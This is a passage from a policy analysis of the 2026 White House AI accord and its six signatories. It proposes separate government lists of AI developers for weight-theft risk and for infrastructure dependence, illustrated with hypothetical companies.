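The federal government already has a public list of AI companies that have accepted special responsibilities, although it wasn't meant to identify critical infrastructure. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

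*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Under the accord, these companies should set up internal controls on what their models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord imposes no legal requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

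Accounts of the accord mention no compute threshold, capability test or other rule for choosing the six. Membership seems to have depended on who was invited and willing to join. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the pledge at a state dinner the week before. Reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) say that he then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

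Those two are the most noticeable absences. Both train models and run cloud platforms on which other developers and many essential services rely, so they would be early candidates for any list concerned with outages. In July 2023 they were among the seven companies that made voluntary AI commitments to President Biden, as O'Brien and Miller reported. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The 2026 list is less than half as long as those two groups combined, yet it includes xAI, which was in neither. It also includes Nvidia, even though Nvidia earns most of its money from chips. The Chinese open-weight developers whose models run in American products are also absent, as one would expect.

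Among the invented companies, Alder would almost certainly sign such an accord. Elm might, if it were as prominent as Meta. Birch trains a frontier model but hasn't released one, so a strict reading of "train and deploy" would leave it out. Nobody would invite Hazel. A list based on prominence includes much the same companies as a test based on company size, except for large companies that choose not to sign.

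According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the signatories have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Officials could eventually learn a good deal from the audits about how dangerous each company's models are, but probably not how long a hospital could manage without one, because the controls concern how models behave rather than who relies on them.

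The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Congress would then need a criterion for which companies to cover, because attendance at a meeting is a poor basis for a law. If it named the six, Microsoft and Amazon would remain free of the duties, as would a seventh company with an equally dangerous model until Congress acted again.

### Separate lists for loss of service and for theft

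Most of the mistakes in the comparison come from applying one rule to unrelated harms. Officials could keep two lists instead. A theft list would apply the capability test to each developer's best unpublished model and would contain Alder and Birch. A service list would use the dependence test and would contain Alder, Cedar and Hazel. It would cover tampering as well as outages, because for both, officials need to know which essential services use a model and what they would do without it. Elm and Rowan would be on neither list. Officials would use compute and user numbers only to decide which developers to examine.

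This gives the same result as the weighted score with a cutoff of 30, but it doesn't depend on the weights. If Elm gained 22 million users, it might get a closer examination, but it wouldn't be listed unless the examination found a reason to list it.

Each list could also have its own agency and timetable, with reviews every few months for the theft list and every year for the service list. The NSA has the skills to test models for the theft list. The White House task force following up the accord might oversee that work, since Stan reports that the Director of National Intelligence chairs it. The service list depends on information from hospitals and utilities, which CISA already works with. Experts told Geller that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA, and compiling a service list would consist largely of such work.

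The theft list would have to stay secret, but officials could share parts of the service list. CISA could tell the 30 utilities in confidence that they all rely on Hazel, so they don't all plan to borrow the same spare staff in an emergency.

The main drawback is duplication. Alder would get two notices and deal with two agencies, which might give it conflicting instructions about the same servers. The government has also struggled to maintain even one list of critical assets. A shared register could reduce both problems if it had one entry for each company and recorded separately whether theft, an outage or tampering was the reason for listing it.

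Some developers on the service list would also need protection against theft. Hazel's model is no use for hacking, so it would never be on the theft list, but a thief could use a copy of its weights to work out how to corrupt the real service. Its entry on the service list would therefore have to cover protection of the weights.

The Secretary could start the service list under Section 9 as it stands, with companies like Hazel that run a model for infrastructure operators. Cedar would have to wait for a ruling on the information technology exclusion or an amendment to it. The theft list needs new wording, because Birch's model isn't vital to anyone. A President could supply that wording in an executive order covering any AI system whose theft could reasonably result in catastrophic effects, whether or not anyone depends on the system. Binding security duties would still need authority from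 Congress.
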